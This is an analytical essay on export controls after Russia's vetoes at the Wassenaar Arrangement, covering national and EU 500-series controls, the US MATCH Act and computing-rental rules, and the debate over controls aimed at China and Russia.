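The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that members met in Vienna on 30 November 2022 for their first plenary since 2019. It was also their first since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI write that members have failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries since 2022. They name quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as subjects that members discussed at Wassenaar and that governments later controlled on their own.

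Because the deliberations are confidential, there is little public evidence on individual vetoes. Russia reportedly blocked US proposals on certain quantum technologies, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a SIPRI review of 2023. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls. On chipmaking tools, they cite only a prediction by the Dutch trade minister, who planned to propose new controls but thought consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block them.

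The European Commission made the firmest official statement about Russia's role in the memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). It wrote that the regimes had made few list changes in 2024 because of difficulties in reaching agreement "as a result of the behaviour of Russia".

Russia is probably not the only cause of delay. Brockmann and Héau point out that technology can change fast enough to make a proposed entry partly outdated before members agree on it. Other members may also have opposed some proposals without saying so, if they expected Russia to object.

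Russia has used the consensus rule on other matters too. It has kept Montenegro from joining, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, which draws on reporting by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Brockmann and Héau found that Russia seemed willing to accept very few states as chair in the three regimes to which it belongs.

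### What members still agree on

Members still update the lists. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components and clarified entries on sonar, optical sensors and encryption. The revisions from the December 2025 meeting, to entries such as those on lasers and seabed surveying equipment, were similarly modest. AI chips, chipmaking tools and quantum computers do not appear in the chair's summary of that meeting.

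The summary may be incomplete, but the EU's later treatment of the 2025 changes supports it. According to AEB, the EU put its new chip and toolmaking items in the 500 series, outside the agreed list.

The next plenary, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary meeting, was due in Vienna in December 2026 under a South Korean chair. No outcome had been published by 5 December. The meeting may be later in the month, since the chair issued the 2025 statement on the last day of that year's meeting.

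### From a failed proposal to national law

Officials and commentators call the workaround "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS also uses the phrase for proposals to exclude Russia or build a new regime, but in practice it has meant something more modest:

1. A member proposes a control, and the Experts Group works on the wording and thresholds.
2. The plenary fails to reach consensus, so the Wassenaar list does not change.
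3. Governments that supported the proposal write the text, or something close to it, into their own control lists.
4. Some of them then ease licensing for trade with others that have done the same.

A member can also announce national controls before proposing them at Wassenaar. The Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023, as part of a wider alignment with US policy on China, and planned to base its Wassenaar proposal on them.

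Most of the early national measures came in 2024. The table gives the main ones in the timeline that CSIS compiled.

| Date in 2024 | State | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
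| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking tools, gate-all-around transistors, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking tools |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

These dates do not all mark the same legal step. The British date is when ministers laid the UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) before Parliament. The regulations took effect on 1 April. Spain and Australia also updated their rules that August.

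The governments gave similar reasons for adopting the controls. Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", and Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway stressed that a control works only if as many countries as possible introduce the same one, because buyers can otherwise get around it.

### The US licence exception

The US measure of 6 September 2024 also rewarded other governments for adopting the controls. BIS created a licence exception that lets companies export certain newly controlled items without applying for a licence if the destination country has an equivalent control. For example, an American company could ship a listed quantum component to Japan without an individual licence if BIS had recognised Japan's control on that component.

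According to CSIS, eleven countries qualified for the exception at first: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. It covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for all of them. BIS can add a country when that country changes its law, without a plenary meeting or the consent of any third state.

The United States alone decides whose controls count as equivalent. CSIS warns that if partners do not adopt matching controls, the United States may return to rules that apply directly to foreign companies. Joining the arrangement is voluntary, but governments have to consider that possibility when they decide.

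### National lists inside the European Union

EU states face a further difficulty because they share a single market. Annex I of the EU dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, is a common control list that binds all 27 states. Article 9 lets a state control additional items through a national list. The state notifies the Commission and the other EU states, and the Commission publishes the national lists together. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the latest compilation came out in July.

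Article 10 lets EU states use a list published by another member state. If France lists an item and Germany does not, the German authorities can still require a licence to export it from Germany. They must first inform the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns. The power therefore applies case by case, and it helps only if the authorities learn of the shipment in time.

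If France controls an item and another EU state does not, a dealer could buy it in France, move it freely to the other state and export it from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping", according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which reports on a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. More than half of the EU states had added national controls to the common list, and the Commission saw a risk of an "incoherent patchwork".

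### How the EU adopted the blocked items

The Commission said in a white paper of 24 January 2024 that it wanted controls to apply uniformly and simultaneously in all 27 states, but that it lacked the legal authority to adopt them independently of the multilateral regimes, except for cybersurveillance items. Wassenaar's members are individual states, not the Commission.

EU governments first considered new legislation. CSIS describes a proposal, reviewed by ministers in May 2024, for a legal framework that would let EU states adopt controls despite a Russian veto. The ministers asked for "further analysis" of an act allowing the "temporary introduction of new items" to the EU list. In the end, the Commission used its existing power under Article 17 of the dual-use regulation to amend the list through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where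 the national governments sit, objects.

On 23 May 2025 the EU states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed. The Commission published the regulation on 14 November, and it took effect the next day.

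Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's alert, notes that this was the first time the EU list had included items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed to control. An exporter still needs a licence for a 500-series chip, as for any other item in Annex I.

The Commission used the same method again on 14 September 2026, when it announced an update that covered the regimes' 2025 decisions and, according to The Brussels Times, additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. It published the update as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November, and the regulation took effect the next day. The 500 series now looks like part of the yearly update rather than a single emergency measure.

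### The legal basis in Article 17

Article 17 lets the Commission change the list only in conformity with obligations and commitments that EU states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". Whether the 500 series is legal depends on what counts as such a commitment.

On a narrow reading, a Wassenaar member accepts a commitment only when the plenary adopts a decision by consensus. If Russia objects, there is no decision for the Commission to put into EU law. The Commission reads the clause more broadly. It wrote in its memorandum that its power extends to certain commitments that states have made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added" to Wassenaar's list. On this view, a group of members can accept a commitment among themselves even if the Arrangement as a whole has not adopted it.

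The wording allows the broad reading because it refers to what states have accepted as members, not to what the regimes have decided. The politics also favour that reading. All 27 governments had agreed to the controls, so the Commission was not imposing them on an unwilling state, and the Parliament and the Council could each have stopped the act.

Some doubt remains. The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, describe decisions on listed items as taking place within "internationally agreed" controls, and it is debatable whether a text that failed in Vienna counts as internationally agreed. The Commission's own white paper had said that the EU could not act independently of the regimes. The commitments of May 2025 may have provided the required link to a regime, but they came from the same governments that wanted the new controls. If any promise among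 EU states counts as such a link, the requirement does little to limit the Commission.

Cyprus is the only EU state outside Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted any commitments as a member. The word "also" in the notice may be meant to allow for this, by implying that the states accepted the commitments in some other capacity as well.

No one appears to have challenged the 500 series in court. An exporter who was refused a licence, or prosecuted for shipping without one, could challenge the entries' validity before a national court, which could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Unless that happens, companies have little choice but to treat the entries as valid.

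This method could also stall within the EU. The Commission relied on a notice that all EU states had accepted the commitments. The wording of Article 17 does not settle whether such unanimity is legally required. If it is, one EU government could hold up a new entry much as Russia does in Vienna, although consensus among 27 states is easier to reach than among 42.

### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU's common list at Brexit but has since matched the 500 series closely. Its 2024 national entries had numbers beginning with "PL". In late 2025 the government moved them into the main British dual-use list as "500 series" items, keeping the old numbers for reference, according to Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025). It added new entries on chipmaking tools at the same time. A company that sells from both Britain and Germany can therefore use largely the same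 classification for both.

The next British update follows the same pattern. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) proposed two sets of changes. One reflected the regimes' 2025 decisions. The other, which the government attributed to Britain's "wider international commitments", covered chipmaking tools, advanced computing and specialised materials. According to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and the changes were due to take effect on 1 December, subject to parliamentary procedure.

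British updates still take effect on different dates from the EU's. In 2025 the British update took effect on 16 December, 31 days after the European one, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* shows. Under the planned timetable, the gap would be 11 days in 2026. EU dual-use rules continue to apply to exports from Northern Ireland, so during these gaps companies in Belfast and Liverpool may be subject to different control lists.

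### What the method keeps and what it loses

Wassenaar minus one keeps much of the Arrangement's technical work. Experts from many countries have usually tested a control's wording before any government enacts it, so exporters in Tokyo and Munich are more likely to classify the same machine in the same way. This is probably the method's main advantage over controls that one government writes alone.

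Members that adopt controls Russia blocks can also keep them country-neutral, like Wassenaar controls. The 500 series lists items rather than target states, and national lists in the EU apply to exports to all destinations outside the EU's customs territory unless an entry provides otherwise.

The most visible loss is coordinated timing. France introduced its national controls in February 2024, and the EU-wide entries took effect in November 2025. For an item on both lists, a French company needed a licence about 21 months before a competitor in an EU state that had no national control. Wassenaar members also implement agreed changes on different dates, but they all start from the same plenary decision.

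Industry groups disagreed about the remedy. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, mainly German, wanted members to implement the controls they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the deadlock had led to more uncoordinated national decisions, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said smaller companies struggled with conflicting national rules. The 500 series addresses much of this problem within the EU but does little about differences with other supplier countries.

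Participation is also incomplete. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, refers only to "a growing number of states" adopting controls on the blocked items. The 26 EU states in Wassenaar and the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway make up 32 of the 42 members. The other ten are Argentina, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Some of these ten may also have adopted similar controls, but no Wassenaar decision requires them to.

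Controlling items outside the agreed list may also weaken information sharing. Wassenaar members must tell one another when they refuse a licence for an item on that list. If Germany refuses to license a 500-series machine, which is not on the list, the Wassenaar rules do not seem to require it to tell Japan, where the same buyer might apply next. Governments can share this information separately, but they need to set up a second channel to do so.

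Bromley and Maletta argue that adopting controls outside the regimes disrupts the procedures that members have developed over decades for assessing technology, sharing information and coordinating national rules. They are mainly concerned about unilateral and coercive controls. Wassenaar minus one does less damage because it uses the Arrangement's own discussions, but it also depends on them. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut staff contact with foreign governments. If American experts stop attending, other members may have less shared text to adopt.

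Russia remains a member and can take part in the technical discussions. It can no longer stop willing suppliers from controlling an item, but it can probably still learn which technologies they consider militarily important.

### Proposals for a new regime

Some critics want to replace the Arrangement or supplement it with a new body. Brockmann and Héau found that in 2023 these calls came mainly from US officials and commentators, some of whom proposed a fifth regime alongside the existing four. Two Swedish industry associations asked the EU to set up its own export control regime. CSIS reports that other experts favour small groups modelled on the G7 that include major technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands, because fewer members can share information and make decisions more quickly.

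No government has created such a regime, partly because many countries refer to the Wassenaar dual-use list in their own law, and closing the Arrangement could unsettle national rules that work reasonably well. Non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have also adopted similar controls. A new group would start without these followers and might not attract members such as India and Türkiye, which give Wassenaar much of its breadth. Expelling Russia instead would need Russia's consent, and CSIS warns that trying could alienate other members and produce a "minus several" arrangement.

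The purpose of a new regime is also in dispute. According to CSIS, European governments worry that a US-led group would openly target China and endanger their trade and investment there. There is also concern that its controls might favour American companies. Excluding Russia would remove one veto, but members would still have to agree on how to treat China, and it is not clear that they do.

Wassenaar minus one has probably also made replacing the regime less urgent, since governments can already adopt the controls they want and members still agree on small updates through the existing regimes. Bromley and Maletta take the regimes' survival and the lack of support for alternatives as evidence that the regimes still play a unique role. That may be too generous, since a regime can also survive because its members cannot agree on a replacement.

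They instead suggest that members consider bringing China further into the regimes, for example by reviewing its stalled application to join Wassenaar, in the hope that it would align its controls with the common lists. They acknowledge that this would be very difficult at present. Membership would also give China a veto over new entries under the current rules.

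## The argument for controls aimed at China and Russia

Bringing China into Wassenaar has little appeal for supporters of targeted controls, who see its growing military power as the main reason to restrict AI hardware. Their argument about China has four premises and a conclusion:

- Advanced computing adds to military power.
- Foreign suppliers cannot reliably tell civilian users in China from military ones.
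- A few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, make the essential chips and chipmaking tools.
- A control by one supplier fails if another supplier fills the order.
- Supplier states should therefore restrict exports to China together.

US officials and legislators from both parties have defended all of these claims, and some researchers who criticise recent US policy accept several of them. The argument about Russia is different because Russia is already fighting a war with weapons that contain foreign electronics.

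### What computing adds to military power

US officials made the military case in October 2022, when they restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* quotes them as saying that China used these items to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make its military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. They also cited autonomous military systems and human rights abuses.

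The uses differ in how much computing they need. Weapons designers simulate explosions and airflow on very large computers. An air force can train a modest model to find vehicles in satellite images, and a drone can run a small one on a cheap chip. Training a general model that writes attack code or helps staff officers compare war plans may take tens of thousands of data-centre chips.

The US rule of November 2026 concentrates on the largest uses of rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that large amounts of it could help a state train and run models for weapons development, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation. It said only that these activities "could threaten" US security.

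Legislators have made a stronger claim in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools. Its opening findings describe AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", and the Senate version has the same wording. The House bill has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

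Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI write that the United States has restricted chip exports since 2018 both to hold back China's military and to maintain its own technological leadership. Many supporters see these as one aim, because they expect the country with the stronger computing industry to have the stronger armed forces. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, argued in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. NATO reasoned similarly in the 1950s. However, seeking the largest possible lead would justify restricting many products only distantly related to weapons.

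### Why the controls cover civilian buyers in China

Ordinary licensing depends on telling civilian buyers from military ones. If a Shanghai hospital orders chips for medical imaging, a licensing officer checks the hospital, its stated use and its links with the armed forces. Supporters of targeted controls argue that this check doesn't work in China because of military-civil fusion, a state policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the military. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in the mid-2010s.

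The use of AI chips is especially hard to check. The same chip can train a medical model one day and a targeting model the next, and inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal which. A hospital could also sign an honest end-user statement and later lend its computers to a military institute.

Both versions of the MATCH Act cite China's policy of military-civil fusion. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) names five companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, whose work on advanced chips it calls especially crucial to that policy. The House version names fifteen, ten of which make chipmaking equipment. Neither bill gives evidence of what these companies supply to the armed forces.

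For the argument to hold, it is enough that foreign governments cannot find out which Chinese companies help the military. This is much easier to believe than the claim that all of them do. But the existence of China's military-civil fusion policy doesn't show how well it works, or how often civilian buyers have passed chips to military users.

The US has moved from restricting individual companies towards distrusting whole industries. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive specified goods. According to CSIS, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. BIS added many of these companies for helping Russia evade controls, so the figures overstate the growth in concern about China's own military. They still suggest why officials might prefer a rule for the whole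 country, since a listed company can set up a new company under another name.

### Why suppliers would need to act together

The MATCH Act claims in its findings that the United States and its allies have an advantage in making advanced chips and the equipment and software used to produce them. ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, and Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the other tools that a modern chip factory needs.

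The bill also turns this premise into a legal test. It covers tools that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Wassenaar's criterion of foreign availability is similar. The Senate version defines comparability more concretely, counting a Chinese tool as comparable if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be at least as willing to mass-produce chips with it as with the leading tool. But both versions cover some tools by name, and the House version applies the test as of the date of enactment, so a tool could stay controlled after Chinese companies had learned to make it.

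If companies in several allied countries make similar tools, the main effect of a control by one country is that its own companies lose sales. American toolmakers lost orders in China to European competitors this way in the 1990s. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, calls the current difference between US and partner rules the "allied gap".

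Researchers with different views of US policy agree that joint action is needed. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep this equipment from China, and they call it critical to China's military ambitions. CSIS's researchers object to using export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks, but they too regard controls by several suppliers as the most effective way to deny China sensitive technology.

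There is also a commercial motive for the controls. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is the Senate bill's lead sponsor, stresses that they would apply uniformly to US and allied companies. American toolmakers would benefit from this even if the controls did nothing to slow China's armed forces. The commercial motive doesn't make the security argument wrong, but allies have some reason to ask whether a particular control serves security or commerce.

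Governments could act jointly without naming a target, by listing a tool for all destinations, as Wassenaar does, and quietly refusing licences for China. Supporters prefer to name the country for two practical reasons. If each government decides on licences for itself, one could approve a sale that the others would refuse, whereas a shared policy of denial settles the decision in advance. A control on named states also spares exporters from seeking a licence for every sale to a friendly country.

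### The argument about Russia

The case for controls on Russia depends much less on predictions about whether computing power might affect a future war. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have repeatedly found Western-made chips in the missiles and drones it has fired.

The difficulty of separating civilian from military users matters less for controls on a whole country, because a government at war can requisition what it needs from any company in its territory. Such controls therefore need little further justification. Bromley and Maletta write that the EU's recent discussions of export controls have centred on preventing diversion, particularly of European goods into weapons that Russia uses against Ukraine.

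The controls on Russia are also closer to sanctions than those on China. Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* describes the EU's controls as a limit on Russia's access to dual-use technology and as economic pressure for a negotiated end to the war. In principle, Russia could end them by ending the war. The US controls on China have no comparable condition, since China can hardly meet a demand to stop becoming more capable.

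The argument for controls aimed at Russia is weakest on supply. Missiles mostly use ordinary processors, memory chips and other parts that also go into cars and washing machines. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan put common types of integrated circuit in the top tier of their joint list of goods that Russia's weapons makers most need. Many factories make such parts and thousands of dealers resell them, so no small group of companies can withhold them the way a few allied companies can withhold advanced lithography machines.

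The arguments about Russia and China therefore support different controls. Keeping cheap chips, such as those used in washing machines, out of Russian missiles requires broad trade restrictions and close checks on resellers, including those in China. Limiting China's ability to train large AI models requires controls on a small number of very advanced products, such as the H200.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

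Suppliers can form a coalition by agreement, but the United States can also apply pressure through foreign direct product rules. These rules extend US licensing requirements to some goods made abroad with US technology, even if the goods contain no US parts.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan designs a chip with American software, etches it on an American machine, and sells it to a company in China. Even though the chip has never been in the United States, US rules may still require a licence if the factory used the specified US technology and the rules cover the chip's destination or customer.

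The 25 per cent test, which did not cover ASML's machine for SMIC, was based on the value of US components. A foreign direct product rule depends on how a company makes a product, so it can apply even when US components account for little of the product's value.

The United States widened its use of these rules in stages. As Mariani recounts, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in 2019. In 2020 it began requiring licences for foreign-made chips bound for companies on the list if the makers had used US technology. BIS applied the method to advanced chips for China in October 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the method further in December 2024, including to some chipmaking tools.

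Foreign companies have reason to comply even though they are outside US territory. ASML makes light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and other toolmakers depend on American parts, software or customers. If ASML or Tokyo Electron broke such a rule, the United States could in theory cut them off from American technology, fine them and seize their assets, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

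The pressure on companies also puts pressure on their governments. CSIS gives the example of ASML, whose lithography equipment BIS claimed authority over until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. A government that cooperates can make licensing decisions about its own companies that Washington might otherwise make. Its cooperation is therefore not entirely voluntary, though it may also agree with the controls.

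### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would set a timetable for this pressure. It would apply to "allied supplier countries", which the bill defines as any country that makes covered tools and is not a country of concern. The main ones are the Netherlands and Japan. The countries of concern in the House version include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

These governments would have to adopt two kinds of control:

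- **Countrywide controls** would require them to refuse licences to export or service covered tools anywhere in a country of concern. Existing factories that foreign companies own there would be exempt, so Samsung could probably keep equipping its memory plant in Xi'an.
- **Facility controls** would require them to refuse exports and servicing to particular factories. This restriction covers almost any item within reach of US export law, including ordinary parts and materials.

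The tool list would expand to cover every immersion lithography machine, including older models now exempt under a numerical threshold for alignment accuracy. It would also cover equipment for cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition.

The House bill also covers a broad range of factories. It includes those that make advanced chips in a country of concern, and any facility that Huawei, SMIC or certain other companies own or have ever owned. A joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker could be enough to bring a facility under the controls.

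The rules on servicing may matter as much as those on sales. Lithography and etching machines need regular repairs, calibration and software updates, and the bill counts all of these as servicing, even if provided remotely. A Chinese factory that bought its machines legally years ago could therefore lose the manufacturer's support.

The U.S. House of Representatives version sets these deadlines:

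| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | US agencies begin talks with allied supplier countries |
| 60 days | The agencies give Congress a list of covered tools and factories |
| 90 days | They report on the talks and name countries that have not adopted the controls |
| 150 days | They certify that all supplier countries have adopted matching controls, or list those that have not |
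| Up to 240 days | Latest deadline if the agencies use a single waiver of up to 90 days |
| 5 years | The law expires |

To use the waiver, the agencies would have to certify that an allied government was taking concrete, verifiable steps and that the delay served US national security. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy would also have to agree.

If a supplier country missed the deadline, the United States would extend its own controls to tools, components and servicing from that country. The country's companies would then face US penalties for sales that were legal at home, though the bill imposes no direct penalty on its government. Once the country adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules.

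The bill also makes it easier to claim jurisdiction. It sets the permitted share of US content at zero, so one controlled American component could be enough. It separately covers foreign products containing chips it presumes were designed or made with US technology. Since most complex machines contain such chips, few modern chipmaking tools would be outside its reach.

ChinaTalk says the two versions differ mainly in tone. The Senate findings call a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, the best path to common controls. But the Senate version would also require US agencies to certify, before the United States extended its controls to a country, that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine US security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could perhaps use these conditions to justify not extending the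 controls.

Sponsors argue that the threat would help the talks, and the Office of Senator Kim, a Democratic sponsor, describes the deadlines as leverage for negotiations. Bromley and Maletta cite US observers who think the effort would probably fail unless Washington resumed serious negotiations with its partners on export controls. These views are compatible, since a deadline is of little use if few officials are negotiating.

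### The bill's status in December 2026

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. By July, legislators were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. China denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

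The defence bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures to it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The third measure is the Chip Security Act.

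A senior House Republican released the text of the combined bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They write that the chip measures gained momentum after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, confirms that the MATCH Act is one of the three acts added to the bill. The duties and deadlines above come from the versions introduced in April, and negotiators may have changed them.

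### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can also get advanced computing without chipmaking tools, by buying finished chips through a third country or renting them there. The United States has tried two ways of closing these routes.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered nearly the whole world. BIS intended it to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers that accepted security conditions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners faced few restrictions, about 120 countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and about 25 faced an embargo. The middle tier included Poland and Switzerland, both Wassenaar members.

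US officials reasoned that any country with unrestricted access could become a route to China. But the rule burdened far more buyers than the ones they were worried about. Companies and partner governments protested, and BIS abandoned the rule before most of its requirements applied.

The replacement rule of November 2026 identifies its targets more narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it but credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. The central test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which determines whose rented computing power counts towards the rule's licensing limit. The countries covered include China and Russia. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

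Under this test, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. The older controls were based mainly on where the hardware went, so they often would not have covered such a company. For example, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor.

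A company's headquarters is fairly easy to check, but the company can also move it fairly easily. Partly for this reason, the rule requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a supplier can't rely on a Singapore address alone. Morrison Foerster adds that suppliers can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign-made product, because the control has no minimum threshold for US content.

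The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. None of the five is a Wassenaar member. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore avoid the licensing process its Malaysian competitor must go through. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and those that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

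BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not consider them the same security threat. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad to run one. The exemption spares a large civilian use, but it relies on data centre operators knowing what their customers are running.

### From useful to decisive

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that, because advanced computing is useful to an army, withholding it would make a large military difference. Fuel, lorries and mathematicians are also useful to armies. Justifying a costly control requires some reason to think that the army is limited by computing power rather than by data, skilled staff or weapons production.

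Military-civil fusion makes this step harder in one respect. Suppose a country has computing power C, its armed forces need a share s of it, and export controls remove a fraction r. If the government serves the armed forces first, they run short only when:

(1 − r)C < sC, which means r > 1 − s

If the armed forces need 5 per cent of the country's computing power, controls would have to remove more than 95 per cent before the military ran short. Civilian companies would bear all the losses up to that point. The more freely the state can move chips from civilian to military users, the less partial controls seem to hurt the military.

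Defenders of the controls can reply that the calculation measures the wrong thing. An army that wants the best general AI model depends on what its country's industry can train, and one very large training run may need a substantial share of the country's best chips. If civilian companies fall behind, so will the models available to the army. I think this is a good answer for large general models, where the November rule sets its limit. It works poorly for drone guidance or image recognition, which need far less computing power.

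Another reply is that a control can be worth having even if it is not decisive. If war over Taiwan would be catastrophic, even a small reduction in China's chance of winning one, or in its willingness to start one, might justify large commercial losses. This is reasonable, but the case for a control then depends on how much it slows China's armed forces and how much it costs. Showing that a control is useful does not settle either amount, and it gives governments no clear point at which to stop adding products to the list.

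Defenders of the controls also argue that a government can refuse a sale today and approve it next year, but it cannot recall a lithography machine that has reached a Chinese factory, where it may run for decades. This argument supports caution over chipmaking tools more than over chips, which newer models surpass within a few years.

US policy does not treat every advanced chip as decisive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of H200 sales, which makes sense only if officials can at least sometimes tell acceptable Chinese buyers from unacceptable ones. The exemption for recommender systems relies on a similar judgment. Defenders of the policy can answer that the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, so the United States keeps its lead while its companies keep some sales. Supporters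 of the AI Overwatch Act want Congress to write that limit into law, at least for Blackwell-class chips, so that an administration cannot trade it away.

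## The arguments against aiming controls at particular states

Two groups of critics object to targeted controls, and they want almost opposite things. Researchers at SIPRI want each control to apply to an item wherever it goes, because they think export controls lose international support when governments use them against a rival. Chipmakers and some officials in the Trump administration care less about the wording of the rule than about letting American companies sell more chips abroad, including to China. A government could adopt the controls SIPRI's researchers prefer and still refuse most Chinese orders case by case. It could also satisfy the second group while keeping a rule that names China, as long as officials approved enough sales.

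### The case for country-neutral controls

No regime can force a government to adopt its control list. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI argue that the lists have legitimacy because they apply to all destinations and serve aims that many governments share, such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If more states use export controls against particular countries, or purely to serve their own strategic interests, other governments may see the whole system as a tool of the strongest suppliers. They would then have less reason to adopt the lists or help enforce them.

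India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them, but both joined at least one regime during the 2000s and 2010s. Governments that joined because they came to think the rules were fair could presumably lose interest if they changed their minds.

The loss could affect controls that have nothing to do with China. Suppose Washington asks a country outside the regimes to stop a shipment of machine tools that may be headed for a missile factory. If that country's ministers believe US export controls mainly protect US companies, they may let the shipment through.

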